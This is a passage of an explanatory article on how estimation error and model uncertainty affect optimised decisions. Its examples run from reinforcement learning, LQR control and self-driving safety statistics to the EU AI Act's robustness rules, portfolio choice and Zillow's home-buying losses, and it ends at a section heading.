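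An inflated estimate does not always lead to a worse decision. If ten options are equally good, the chosen one may fall short of its estimate, but no other choice would have been better. The decision gets worse when a good, well-tested action competes with poorly tested ones. Suppose that one action is worth 1 and the designer knows it exactly, while ten others are worth 0 and their estimates have noise of standard deviation 1. The chance that at least one of the ten looks better than 1 is 82 per cent, so the planner will usually choose a poorly tested action over the better one. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy optimised for a single learned model can be brittle when it visits state-action pairs with little data.

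Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates sceptically by combining each with a prior. If true values vary about as much as the noise, the analyst should move each estimate halfway toward the prior average. This corrects the estimated value of the chosen action, but it does not change the ranking when all the estimates are equally noisy. When the noise is unequal, the correction lowers high estimates for poorly tested actions the most, which can change the choice.

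### What the curse costs on real data

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions from a decade of *Management Science*. All but two estimated a policy's benefit with a model fitted to data, a practice that Bastani and colleagues say produces unwarranted optimism. "Winner's curse" is an older name for a closely related effect in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

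In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) measured the size of the effect in a Markov decision process, using a mail-order clothing company's records of 1.72 million customers over six years. They sorted customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought, how many items they had bought, and the average price. The action was whether to mail a catalogue, which cost about 65 cents. Estimated from all the data, with every state weighted equally, the company's existing policy was worth $28.54 per customer. They treated the model fitted to the full data as the truth, and used small parts of the data to imitate a company with fewer records.

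For the existing policy, 250 separate parts of the data, each with about 657,000 observations, gave an average estimate of $28.65, with a standard deviation of $0.97. The small upward difference was not statistically significant. Theory predicts some bias even without optimisation, because V′ contains the inverse of I − γP′, and errors that average to zero in P′ need not average to zero after the inversion. But this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the random spread shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so the spread is usually larger. The bias grows relative to the spread when the horizon is long. With larger parts of about 1.6 million observations, the bias was 0.4 per cent and the spread 3.3 per cent at γ = 0.98, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 per cent at γ = 0.996. An earlier version of the work, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues,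 2004), advises against correcting the fixed-policy bias because the noise is typically much larger.

Mannor and colleagues optimised a mailing policy for a model fitted to 1.6 million observations, then evaluated the policy on the remaining data. The fitted model overstated the policy's value by an average of 6.3 per cent of the true optimum of $33.59, or about $2.10. The company could gain at most about $5 by replacing its existing policy, so a manager reading the optimiser's output would have expected much more than the new policy could deliver.

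Evaluating the policy on separate data removes this bias, but it doesn't improve the policy. When the planner had a fifth of the records and γ was 0.98, the chosen policy was still 0.9 per cent worse than the best one, a tolerable loss for a catalogue company. The held-out test also works only if the errors in the two samples are independent. A wrong functional form produces the same error in both, so the test doesn't detect it. The catalogue experiment couldn't reveal such an error, because Mannor and colleagues took the full-data model as the truth and drew single observations, not whole customer histories, to make sure the Markov assumption held. The company also didn't mail any catalogues under the new policies.

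### Two actions and a hundred trials

In the catalogue case, the rewards are modest and failures cause only minor losses. A smaller example shows what happens when one outcome is a rare but very large loss. Action A always gives a reward of 10. Action B gives 12 with a probability of 99 per cent, but fails with a probability of 1 per cent and loses 1,000. B's expected reward is 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 1.88, so A is much better.

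A learner that doesn't know action B's failure rate tries B 100 times. It estimates the rate by counting the failures, then picks the action with the higher estimated value.

| Failures seen in 100 trials | Share of learners | Estimated value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 12 | B |
| 1 | 37% | 1.88 | A |
| 2 or more | 26% | −8.24 or less | A |

The estimate of B is right on average across all learners, but the learners who choose B are exactly those who overestimate it, each by 10.12. They lose 8.12 per decision, or four-fifths of the reward from A.

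The learner's model has a small error by the usual measure. It puts the failure rate at 0 when the true rate is 1 per cent, an L1 error of 0.02, which is smaller than the 0.05 used above. The value error is the misplaced probability, 0.01, times the difference of 1,012 between success and failure. Choosing B loses less than 1 per cent of that difference. A theorem that bounds the loss as a fraction of the full range of rewards can therefore hold even when the learner makes the wrong choice.

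B is better than A only if its failure rate is below about 0.2 per cent. By the rule of three, showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1,500 trials without a failure. The learner with 100 clean trials has far too little evidence, yet certainty equivalence leads to the same choice after 100 clean trials as after 1,500. After 300 trials, the share of learners who choose B falls to 5 per cent.

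If the learner keeps operating and updating its estimate, it will usually switch to A after the first failure, which comes after another 100 decisions on average and loses it 1,000. A learner can also make the opposite mistake and choose A when B is better. Suppose B really fails only once in 1,000 uses, so it is worth about 11. Nearly 10 per cent of learners will see a failure in their 100 trials and settle on A. They will then collect no more data on B and never discover the mistake, but they lose only 1 per decision.

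A robust planner, which assumes the worst failure rate that is plausible given the trials, chooses A. So does a planner that averages over its uncertainty. After 100 trials without a failure, it values B at about 2 under the uniform prior and about 7 under the Jeffreys prior. The example is therefore a strong argument against treating zero observed failures as proof of a zero failure rate, but a weaker argument for planning against the worst case, because averaging also leads to A.

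### The case for certainty equivalence

Certainty equivalence has better support than the last example suggests. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues shows that, given a sampler and a fixed number of samples, planning on the counted model is about as good in the worst case as any other method. For linear systems with quadratic costs, control theory has an even more favourable result and a famous warning.

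In the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), the system follows the linear equation given earlier, the controller measures the whole state, and the cost is a sum of squares of the state and the input. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proved that, for small enough ε, an error of at most ε in the estimated weights adds at most a constant times ε² to the cost of the certainty-equivalent controller.

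A small model error of size ε changes the controller's settings by an amount proportional to ε. Because the cost function is smooth and flat near its minimum, this change raises the cost in proportion to ε².

Model errors can have little effect on a controller's performance, as a one-variable system shows. Suppose that state x and input u lead to a next state of x + u plus noise, and that the cost per step is x² + u². If an engineer underestimates the strength of the input by 10 per cent and designs the optimal controller for the wrong model, the long-run cost rises by 0.15 per cent. Doubling the error to 20 per cent roughly quadruples the increase, to about 0.6 per cent. A controller designed for the correct model keeps the system stable until the real input is more than three times as strong as expected.

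The guaranteed loss is proportional to ε for the robust controller of Dean and colleagues and to ε² for certainty equivalence. Since ε shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, a hundred times as much data cuts the bound on the loss tenfold for the robust design and a hundredfold for certainty equivalence. For a controller that keeps learning while it runs, Mania and colleagues derive a total loss that grows roughly with the square root of the running time, compared with the two-thirds power for an earlier method built on the robust design. Over a million steps, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

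When a controller gets only noisy, partial measurements, it also needs a filter to estimate the state, and the filter relies on the model too. The optimal combination is the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian*, or LQG, controller. Engineers knew in the 1970s that LQR controllers, which measure the full state directly, have a guaranteed stability margin. The gain, meaning the strength of the input's effect, can be wrong by a factor of two without making the system unstable. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers have no such guarantee, so even a small error in the gain can make some of them unstable.

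Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, one input and one measurement. The designer sets a weight q on deviations of the state, and s is the strength of the random disturbance. Suppose the true gain is m times the modelled one. The controlled system becomes unstable when

$$m > 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+s}, \quad f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$$

With q and s both equal to 60, d and f are both 10, and an input more than 1 per cent stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable. Larger values of q and s shrink the margin toward zero. The controller is optimal for its model in every case. Doyle added that designers often raised q or s because they believed this made a controller less sensitive to error, and that stable plants can have vanishing margins too. He advised designers to test the margins of each design.

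Mania and colleagues also prove their quadratic result for LQG, and they explain why it doesn't contradict Doyle, who showed that no single margin holds for every LQG problem. The quadratic result allows a different size of error for each problem, and the allowed error shrinks as the controller's gains grow or as the controlled system takes longer to settle. In Doyle's example the gains grow with q and s, so the result covers only smaller and smaller errors.

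The quadratic result therefore applies once the designer has enough data to bring the error below the system's limit. Doyle's result applies before that point, or when nobody has checked what the limit is. Checking is difficult because the limit depends on the true system, which the designer is still estimating. The formula for the limit is also very conservative. The LQR bound contains the fifteenth power of a number that measures the size of the system and its controller, and if that number is 3, the factor is about 14 million. Robust designs have guarantees for larger errors, and Mania and colleagues themselves say robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate.

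Neither result covers the choice between A and B. In a linear-quadratic problem, the controller changes gradually with the model, so a slightly wrong controller performs slightly worse. The learner with two actions switches from A to B as soon as its estimated failure rate drops below 0.2 per cent, and if the estimate is wrong, it loses the whole difference in value between them. Controllers with on-off decisions, hard limits or rare disasters are closer to this case, so a small average error in their models is weak evidence that certainty equivalence is safe.

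## How the cost of failure raises the accuracy required

The accuracy a model needs depends on the cost of a failure. In the two-action example, the learner wrongly chose action B because it estimated B's failure rate as zero instead of the true 1 per cent. This error mattered only because a failure cost 1,000. If a failure had cost 100, B would have been the better action even at its true failure rate, and the error would not have led to a wrong choice.

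### The break-even failure probability

Suppose a risky action pays b when it works and costs C when it fails, and that b exceeds the reward of the safe action by g. If the risky action fails with probability p, its expected reward is (1 − p)b − pC. The safe action pays b − g. The risky action is better when

$$p \;<\; \frac{g}{C+b}$$

In the example, g is 2, b is 12 and C is 1,000, so B is worth choosing only if it fails less than once in 506 uses, or about 0.2 per cent of the time. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs enough trials without a failure that an action at the break-even rate would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

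$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This gives 1,515 clean trials, in line with the rule of three. With b and g fixed, the requirement grows almost exactly in proportion to C:

| Cost of a failure | Break-even failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 56 | 167 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 506 | 1,515 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,006 | about 15,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,006 | about 1.5 million |

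Halving the gain g also doubles the number of trials needed. For the same cost of failure, a learned controller that replaces a competent operator needs more evidence than one that replaces a bad operator, because it usually offers a smaller improvement.

These counts are the best case because they assume no failures during the test. An action that fails once in 1,000 uses is safe enough to choose, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 1,515 trials without a failure. A tester who allows one failure needs about 2,400 trials. Under the general L1 bound on transition probabilities, estimating the failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 470,000 trials, and the number grows with the square of C.

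### Why the trials often can't be run

Running 1,515 trials on a battery on a tariff may be tedious but harmless. When a failure could injure someone, each trial risks causing the harm that testing is meant to prevent, for a gain of 2 over an action known to be safe. Xu and colleagues therefore ask for safety during training as well as after deployment, so that a car doesn't crash while it is learning to drive. Testing in a simulator avoids the injuries, but it can't measure a hazard that the simulator's designers left out.

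Some losses are irreversible. If a failure destroys a machine that would have earned 10 per step indefinitely, the loss includes all those future earnings, worth about 1,000 at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.999. A longer horizon therefore means the same machine needs more trials without a failure. Trials can also take too long. *Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023), a summer-school talk on risk and robustness in reinforcement learning, gives the example of choosing pesticides for a farm. One trial lasts a year, there is no reliable simulator, and a crop failure can be catastrophic. A single farm would need about 1,500 years to complete 1,515 trials.

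Failures can also spread to other systems. Suppose a failure normally costs 1,000, but one in a hundred sets off further failures that bring the cost to a million. The average cost rises to about 11,000, and the number of clean trials needed rises to about 16,500. An isolated pilot plant would never show these further failures, so a tester who relied on it would set C too low and stop testing too early.

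The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND. It calculates how far the cars must drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, for which the formula above gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation treats the human rate as known exactly and assumes that every mile carries the same small risk. If the cars' own death rate were similar to the human one, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles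 without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

Other estimates are higher. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers, and the supplier Mobileye's estimate of 30 billion miles for a 99.9 per cent improvement. It objects that these models use the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is valid for the Mobileye figure, since cars that safe would be expected to cause less than one death in 30 billion miles. It doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula.

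Kalra and Paddock considered it impossible to drive these distances before selling the cars. At the time, Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had reached 270 million autonomous miles by September and reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million in about 16 months (Waymo, 2026). But it accumulated most of that distance by carrying passengers in ordinary traffic, so the deployment served as the test. The total also combines successive versions of the software, and it meets the RAND standard only if none of those miles involved a death.

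Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had on the same routes, over 220 million miles. This is strong evidence about crashes common enough to count, though the cars drove only on urban roads mapped in advance. Shorter records are much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo had no such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have been expected to have about 1.2. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30 per cent chance of the same record.

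### Randomness and ignorance

A failure probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as next summer's weather in Petrik's farm example. *Epistemic* uncertainty is our ignorance of the model, such as not knowing how the pests respond to a pesticide. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

Suppose one company knows that action B fails once in 1,000 uses. A second company thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that B never fails and a 10 per cent chance that it fails once in 100. Both put the probability of failure on the next use at 0.1 per cent, so both compute an expected reward of 10.99.

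If each company uses B once at each of 1,000 plants, both expect one failure on average. For the first company, the chance of five or more failures is less than half a per cent. For the second, it is nearly 10 per cent, because if B is the dangerous kind, it is dangerous at every plant and about ten of them fail. An error in a shared model affects every plant, so it doesn't average out over a large fleet as independent accidents do.

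Trials are also more useful to the second company. After 500 trials without a failure, its probability that B is the dangerous kind falls from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The first company learns nothing from the trials because it already knew the failure rate. A designer who reports only a 0.1 per cent chance of failure leaves out the information needed to decide whether testing is worthwhile.

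### What an average can hide

Petrik shows three farming policies that each average $1,000 in profit a season. The spread of profits differs greatly among them, so a farmer who can't survive one very bad season shouldn't treat them as equal.

*Value at risk* is a common summary of the bad outcomes. At a level of 1 per cent, it is the highest reward that a policy reaches or exceeds at least 99 per cent of the time. If B fails once in 1,000 uses, its 1 per cent value at risk is 12, its reward when nothing goes wrong. It would still be 12 if a failure reduced the reward by a million, because value at risk doesn't measure how bad the worst 1 per cent of outcomes are.

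*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For B at α = 1 per cent, a tenth of that worst fraction consists of failures at −1,000 and the rest of successes at 12, so the average is −89.2. The general definition, for a random reward X, is

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X) = \max_{z}\left\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - X,\, 0)\big]\right\}$$

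At z = 12, the expected shortfall below z is 0.001 × 1,012 = 1.012. Dividing by 0.01 and subtracting from 12 gives −89.2 again. Petrik warns against the popular shortcut of averaging all outcomes at or below the value at risk, which can be badly wrong when outcomes are discrete, as they are here. Every outcome of B is at or below 12, so the shortcut returns the ordinary average of 10.99 instead of the tail average.

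B has a higher expected reward than A (10.99 against 10), but A has a higher CVaR at every α up to about 51 per cent. At 1 per cent, the CVaR is 10 for A and −89.2 for B. CVaR can also be applied to uncertainty about the model. In the second company's case, B is worth 12 if it never fails and 1.88 if it is the dangerous kind. Its average value over the worst 10 per cent of models is therefore 1.88, so a planner using that criterion chooses A. Petrik calls this approach "soft-robust".

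CVaR is harder to use over many steps. The best action may depend on how much the controller has already gained or lost, so the state has to include extra information. Designers can avoid this by applying CVaR separately at each step, but the pessimism then compounds. On all five test problems in Petrik's comparison, policies built this way scored lower than policies that maximised expected reward.

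### The case for expected value

A defender of expected value can argue that the break-even formula comes from an ordinary average and contains no aversion to risk. On this view, the learner with 100 clean trials went wrong by using a failure probability of zero, not by averaging. If one enormous loss is worse than many small ones with the same total, the designer can account for this by raising C or, more generally, by replacing money with a *utility*, a number that measures how good or bad each outcome is. Petrik calls expected utility powerful but difficult to interpret and optimise.

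If B really fails once in 1,000 uses and the owner can absorb each loss, B has a more than 99 per cent chance of being ahead of A after 10,000 uses. A planner that cautiously rejects B because of its CVaR on a single use gives up that gain. The 95 per cent confidence level isn't derived from the costs of failure either. Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes use 50 per cent for components, and at that level 351 trials of B without a failure would be enough.

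This defence is sound if the probabilities are trustworthy, which is a demanding condition. They must be above zero for failures that nobody has seen, include uncertainty about the model as well as randomness, and be accurate on the scale of the break-even rate. When C is 1,000, the data can largely determine the decision. An expected-value planner accepts B after 505 clean trials with the uniform prior, and after 253 with the Jeffreys prior. The choice of prior changes the required number of trials by only a factor of two, so people who disagree about it can run the longer test.

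When C is a million, the same planner needs about 500,000 failure-free trials under one prior and 250,000 under the other. An engineer whose prior puts the failure rate at one in a million would accept B without any trials. If the trials can't be run, the decision depends on the choice of prior, and Petrik notes that the distribution over possible models is often unknown. That is the best argument for also asking how the policy would perform if the prior were wrong.

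### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Permitted measures include backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, developers must reduce the risk that its biased outputs affect its later inputs.

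Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. It doesn't set a confidence level, a number of trials or a maximum failure probability, and it doesn't require a worst-case guarantee against model error. A provider could try to comply with a robust policy, or with an ordinary policy and a reliable backup controller.

The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

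A system on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and new units of the same model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under the amendments, Article 15 also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

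What counts as "appropriate" in practice will depend largely on standards that don't exist yet. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on several subjects, including robustness, according to its *General FAQ*. Following such a standard can give a provider a legal presumption that its system complies. DIN, the German standards body, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 on its project page for the robustness part, *AI trustworthiness framework*.

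## Finance: portfolios, pricing and trading

Decades of market prices are public, so researchers can use real data to measure how much estimation error worsens an optimiser's results. Most of this evidence comes from testing portfolios on past prices, not from portfolios that anyone held. By contrast, Zillow, a US property website, spent its own money buying homes based on its forecasts.

### Choosing a portfolio from estimated returns

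The standard method of portfolio choice goes back to a 1952 paper by the economist Harry Markowitz. An investor divides money among N assets. Let μ be the list of their expected excess returns, meaning returns above what a safe deposit pays. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each return varies and how closely the assets move together. The investor chooses the holdings x that maximise expected return minus a penalty for variance, where λ measures the dislike of risk:

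$$x^{\top}\mu - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,x^{\top}\Sigma\, x, \qquad x^{*} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

Nobody knows μ or Σ, so practitioners usually substitute historical averages, which is certainty equivalence again. Michaud (1989) argued in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the method's major problem is its tendency to maximise the effects of input errors. This tendency is a case of the optimiser's curse, and the inverse of Σ in the formula makes it worse.

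*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example with two assets. Both have a true excess return of 8 per cent a year and a volatility (the standard deviation of the return) of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, the formula for the best portfolio puts 635 per cent of their wealth into the first asset and −535 per cent into the second. A negative holding is a *short sale*, in which the investor borrows an asset and sells it.

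Because the two assets move almost in step, buying one and selling the other looks nearly riskless, so the formula produces a large position on the one-point gap. The investor expects this portfolio to return 14.4 per cent, but its true return is still 8 per cent, and its volatility is 26 per cent instead of 20. With ten years of data, a false gap of at least one point appears about a quarter of the time.

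Banning short sales removes nearly all the harm in this example, because the same wrong estimate then puts everything into the first asset, which has almost the same risk and return as an even split. Michaud recommended constraints and adjusted inputs for such reasons, but still rated optimisation above many ad hoc methods.

### Fourteen models against equal weights

This example comes from a draft of DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009), the best-known study of the problem. The paper compares 14 models of portfolio choice with the *1/N rule*, which puts the same amount into every asset and requires no estimates. Some of the models pull the return estimates toward a common average. Others minimise variance without using expected returns, ban short sales, or combine several portfolios.

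The comparison uses seven sets of monthly returns, including US industries and national stock indexes. In the main test, each model receives the previous 120 months of data and chooses a portfolio for the next month. The window then moves forward a month. DeMiguel and colleagues scored the models on three measures:

- the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation;
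- the *certainty-equivalent return*, which is the safe return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio;
- turnover, the share of the portfolio that the investor has to trade each month.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal weights on any of the three. The draft's monthly Sharpe ratios show how much the plain Markowitz formula loses when it has to work on new data:

| Assets | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz on new data | Equal weights |
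|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value, plus four factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

When its estimates came from the whole dataset, optimisation did two or three times as well as equal weights in the US data. That advantage disappeared on new data. Some of the estimated holdings were absurd, reaching −3.8 million per cent in the industry data. This is partly because the test rescales holdings to sum to 100 per cent, which means dividing by a number close to zero when long and short positions nearly cancel. The optimised portfolios with the best Sharpe ratios did not use the return estimates at all.

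The draft also covers a robust portfolio by Garlappi, Uppal and Wang, which maximises the investor's objective under the least favourable estimates in a plausible set. This portfolio is a weighted average of the Markowitz and minimum-variance portfolios, with more weight on the minimum-variance portfolio as uncertainty grows. DeMiguel and colleagues list it among the strategies that fail to beat equal weights. They give no separate figures for it because, they argue, a mixture must perform somewhere between its two components. But a mixture of two portfolios can have a higher Sharpe ratio than either, so the study is only weak evidence against robust portfolios.

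### Where the 3,000 months come from

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the Markowitz formula needs before it can be expected to beat equal weights. Suppose the investor knows Σ and estimates only μ, from M months of returns. Estimation error then lowers the investor's objective by N/(2λM) on average, because each of the N average returns contributes an error that shrinks in proportion to M. The 1/N rule has no estimation error, but it holds the wrong portfolio. Its shortfall is (S*² − S²)/(2λ), where S* is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and S that of equal weights. Optimisation wins when its shortfall is the smaller one:

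$$M \;>\; \frac{N}{S_*^{2} - S^{2}}$$

For the US stock market, the draft takes S* as 0.15 and S as 0.12. The formula then gives 3,086 months for 25 assets and 6,173 months for 50. Estimating Σ as well raises these numbers, but most of the data is needed to estimate expected returns. The published paper rounds the figures to about 3,000 and 6,000 months, or 250 and 500 years. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

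These figures depend heavily on the two Sharpe ratios. If the best portfolio has a ratio of 0.40 and equal weights 0.20, just over 200 months are enough for 25 assets. In one of the draft's simulated markets the ratios are 0.1477 and 0.1447, and the requirement rises to about 29,000 months. In that market, though, even perfect optimisation would improve the Sharpe ratio by only 2 per cent.

### The defence of optimisation

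Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) argue in *In Defense of Optimization* that equal weights look good only because the tests estimate expected returns from short rolling samples, which often give implausible values. With longer samples, or even just simple, plausible assumptions, their optimised portfolios beat equal weights on new data. They restated the case in a 2025 article of the same title. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, also find that investors with modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from the Markowitz approach.

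These results are compatible with the 3,000-month formula, which assumes that past returns are the investor's only information about future ones. The long-running dispute is about whether investors have better information than that, and some participants have a commercial interest in it. In a 2006 paper, Kritzman called the charge of "error maximization" hype. Michaud (2019), the chief executive of an investment advisory firm, was still answering him in a comment on that paper.

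Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain why equal weights are so hard to beat. Suppose one common factor, such as the overall market, drives all returns, and the remaining risks average out. Equal weights then approach the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows. In their simulations, where the best annual Sharpe ratio is 0.5, equal weights reach 0.41 with five assets and 0.497 with a hundred. The Markowitz formula has the opposite problem, since every extra asset adds another return to estimate. With T months of data and η = N/T, the fraction of the best Sharpe ratio that it achieves is approximately

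$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\eta}{1+\eta/S_*^{2}}}$$

For 25 assets, ten years of data and a best annual ratio of 0.5, this comes to 27 per cent. By the same formula, reaching 85 per cent takes 3,205 months of data, which agrees with the earlier estimate.

Yuan and Zhou also looked for ways to outperform equal weights. They mixed equal weights with the minimum-variance portfolio, using 30 years of data for each estimate, and tested the mixture on US stocks from 2003 to early 2022. With 20 assets, its annual Sharpe ratio was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for equal weights, but it had no advantage with 100 assets.

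Adding information beyond past returns helped more. Machine-learning models ranked companies by their characteristics, and the resulting portfolios were combined with an equally weighted one. From 1997 to 2020, this raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.52 to between 0.85 and 1.26, depending on the model. Excluding the smallest companies, the range was 0.81 to 1.08. This is good evidence that optimising on a learned forecast can be worthwhile, but weaker evidence about the future, since Yuan and Zhou warn that such profits may fade.

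In *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, a replication with data up to 2023, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) found that no strategy systematically beat equal weights. They did find 19 statistically significant improvements in the Sharpe ratio, against 5 in the original study. They attribute the increase to more volatile markets, but luck probably accounts for some of it. They made 72 comparisons and counted results at the 10 per cent level, so they could expect about seven significant improvements even if no strategy were really better. Twelve of the 19 also come from two overlapping datasets.

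Gelmini and Uberti then let the estimation window grow from 10 years to as long as the data allowed. On 21 portfolios of US stocks, the plain Markowitz formula had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.37 after trading costs, twice the 0.19 of equal weights. On US sectors it still lost to equal weights, by 0.12 to 0.22. Longer samples help in some markets, as Kritzman and colleagues argue, and decades of data can be enough, rather than centuries.

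### The cost of an overestimated return

An investor with only one risky asset can't make the mistake of buying 635 per cent of one asset and shorting another. The size of the holding still depends on an estimated return. Let f be the *leverage*, the amount invested per dollar of the investor's own money, so that f = 2 means borrowing a second dollar for each one owned. If μ is now the asset's expected excess return and σ its volatility, the long-run growth rate of the investor's wealth, above the safe rate, is approximately

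$$g(f) = f\mu - \frac{f^{2}\sigma^{2}}{2}$$

The second term is there because losses reduce compound growth more than equal gains raise it. A 50 per cent loss followed by a 50 per cent gain leaves 75 cents of each dollar. Growth is highest at f = μ/σ² and falls to zero at twice that leverage.

Suppose the true excess return is 5 per cent and the volatility 16 per cent. The best leverage is then 1.95, which adds 4.9 per cent a year to growth. With 25 years of data, the standard error of the average return is 16/√25, or 3.2 percentage points. The estimate is at least double the true return about 6 per cent of the time, and an investor who trusts it takes a leverage of 3.9 or more. At 3.9, wealth has a volatility of 62 per cent and grows no faster than a safe deposit, and at higher leverage it grows more slowly than the deposit.

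More frequent prices, such as daily data, improve the estimate of volatility but not of the average return, whose standard error depends on the number of years covered. Reducing that error to one percentage point would take 256 years of data, and returns from that long ago would be a poor guide to today's returns because markets change over time.

Averaged over all possible 25-year samples, estimation error reduces this investor's growth from 4.9 to 2.9 per cent a year. Always taking half the leverage that the estimate recommends is a crude precaution, but it raises average growth to 3.2 per cent. Growth then falls to zero only when the estimate is four times the true value, and the chance of that is less than one in 500,000.

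Planning for the worst case is too cautious here. Even if the estimate is exactly right, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.3 to 11.3 per cent. Because the interval includes negative returns, an investor who guards against every value in it holds none of the asset and gives up all 4.9 points. Whether a worst-case rule is useful depends on how wide the interval is, and for average returns it is usually very wide.

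### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow Offers bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and resold them. The business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead, as chief executive Rich Barton explained in remarks quoted by Fortune (2021). In its results for the third quarter of 2021, Zillow (2021) announced it would close the business. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million the next quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Barton said the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

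Zillow had tested its forecasts on historical data, but it told investors on its earnings call that the errors, in both directions, had been larger than it had modelled as possible. A set of plausible prices built from that history would not have contained the actual prices. The market was also changing quickly. Annual growth in sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 fell from 48 per cent in May to about 3 per cent, according to Bank of America figures in another Fortune (2021) article.

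Zillow increased its purchases faster than it could check its forecasts. Its inventory rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later, according to its *Reported Consolidated Results*. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). A six-month forecast takes six months to test, and by then Zillow owned thousands more homes bought on similar forecasts. Owning many homes did little to protect it from an error about the whole market. The write-down came to about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter.

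Selection may have added to the losses, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Even a forecast that is right on average can therefore lead a buyer to overpay for the homes it gets. The accounts don't separate this effect from the turn in the market. Forecasting wasn't the only problem, since Zillow also blamed low revenue on a shortage of renovation and resale capacity.

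Zillow's home buying is the clearest case in this section of model error causing losses in a deployed system. Its software could have run exactly as intended and still bought homes at prices that were too high. Trading losses caused by software faults are different. A program that sends the same order a thousand times because of a coding mistake loses money even if its price model is perfect. Testing the code can catch that mistake, but a policy designed to withstand wrong price forecasts would not prevent it.

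Zillow could afford the losses because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, and it could stop buying homes. It began 2022 with 10,000 homes and ended the year with none (Zillow, 2023). It also cut about 2,000 of its 8,000 jobs. Buying less until it had checked its first forecasts would have limited the damage, even without robust optimisation.

### What US bank supervisors recommend

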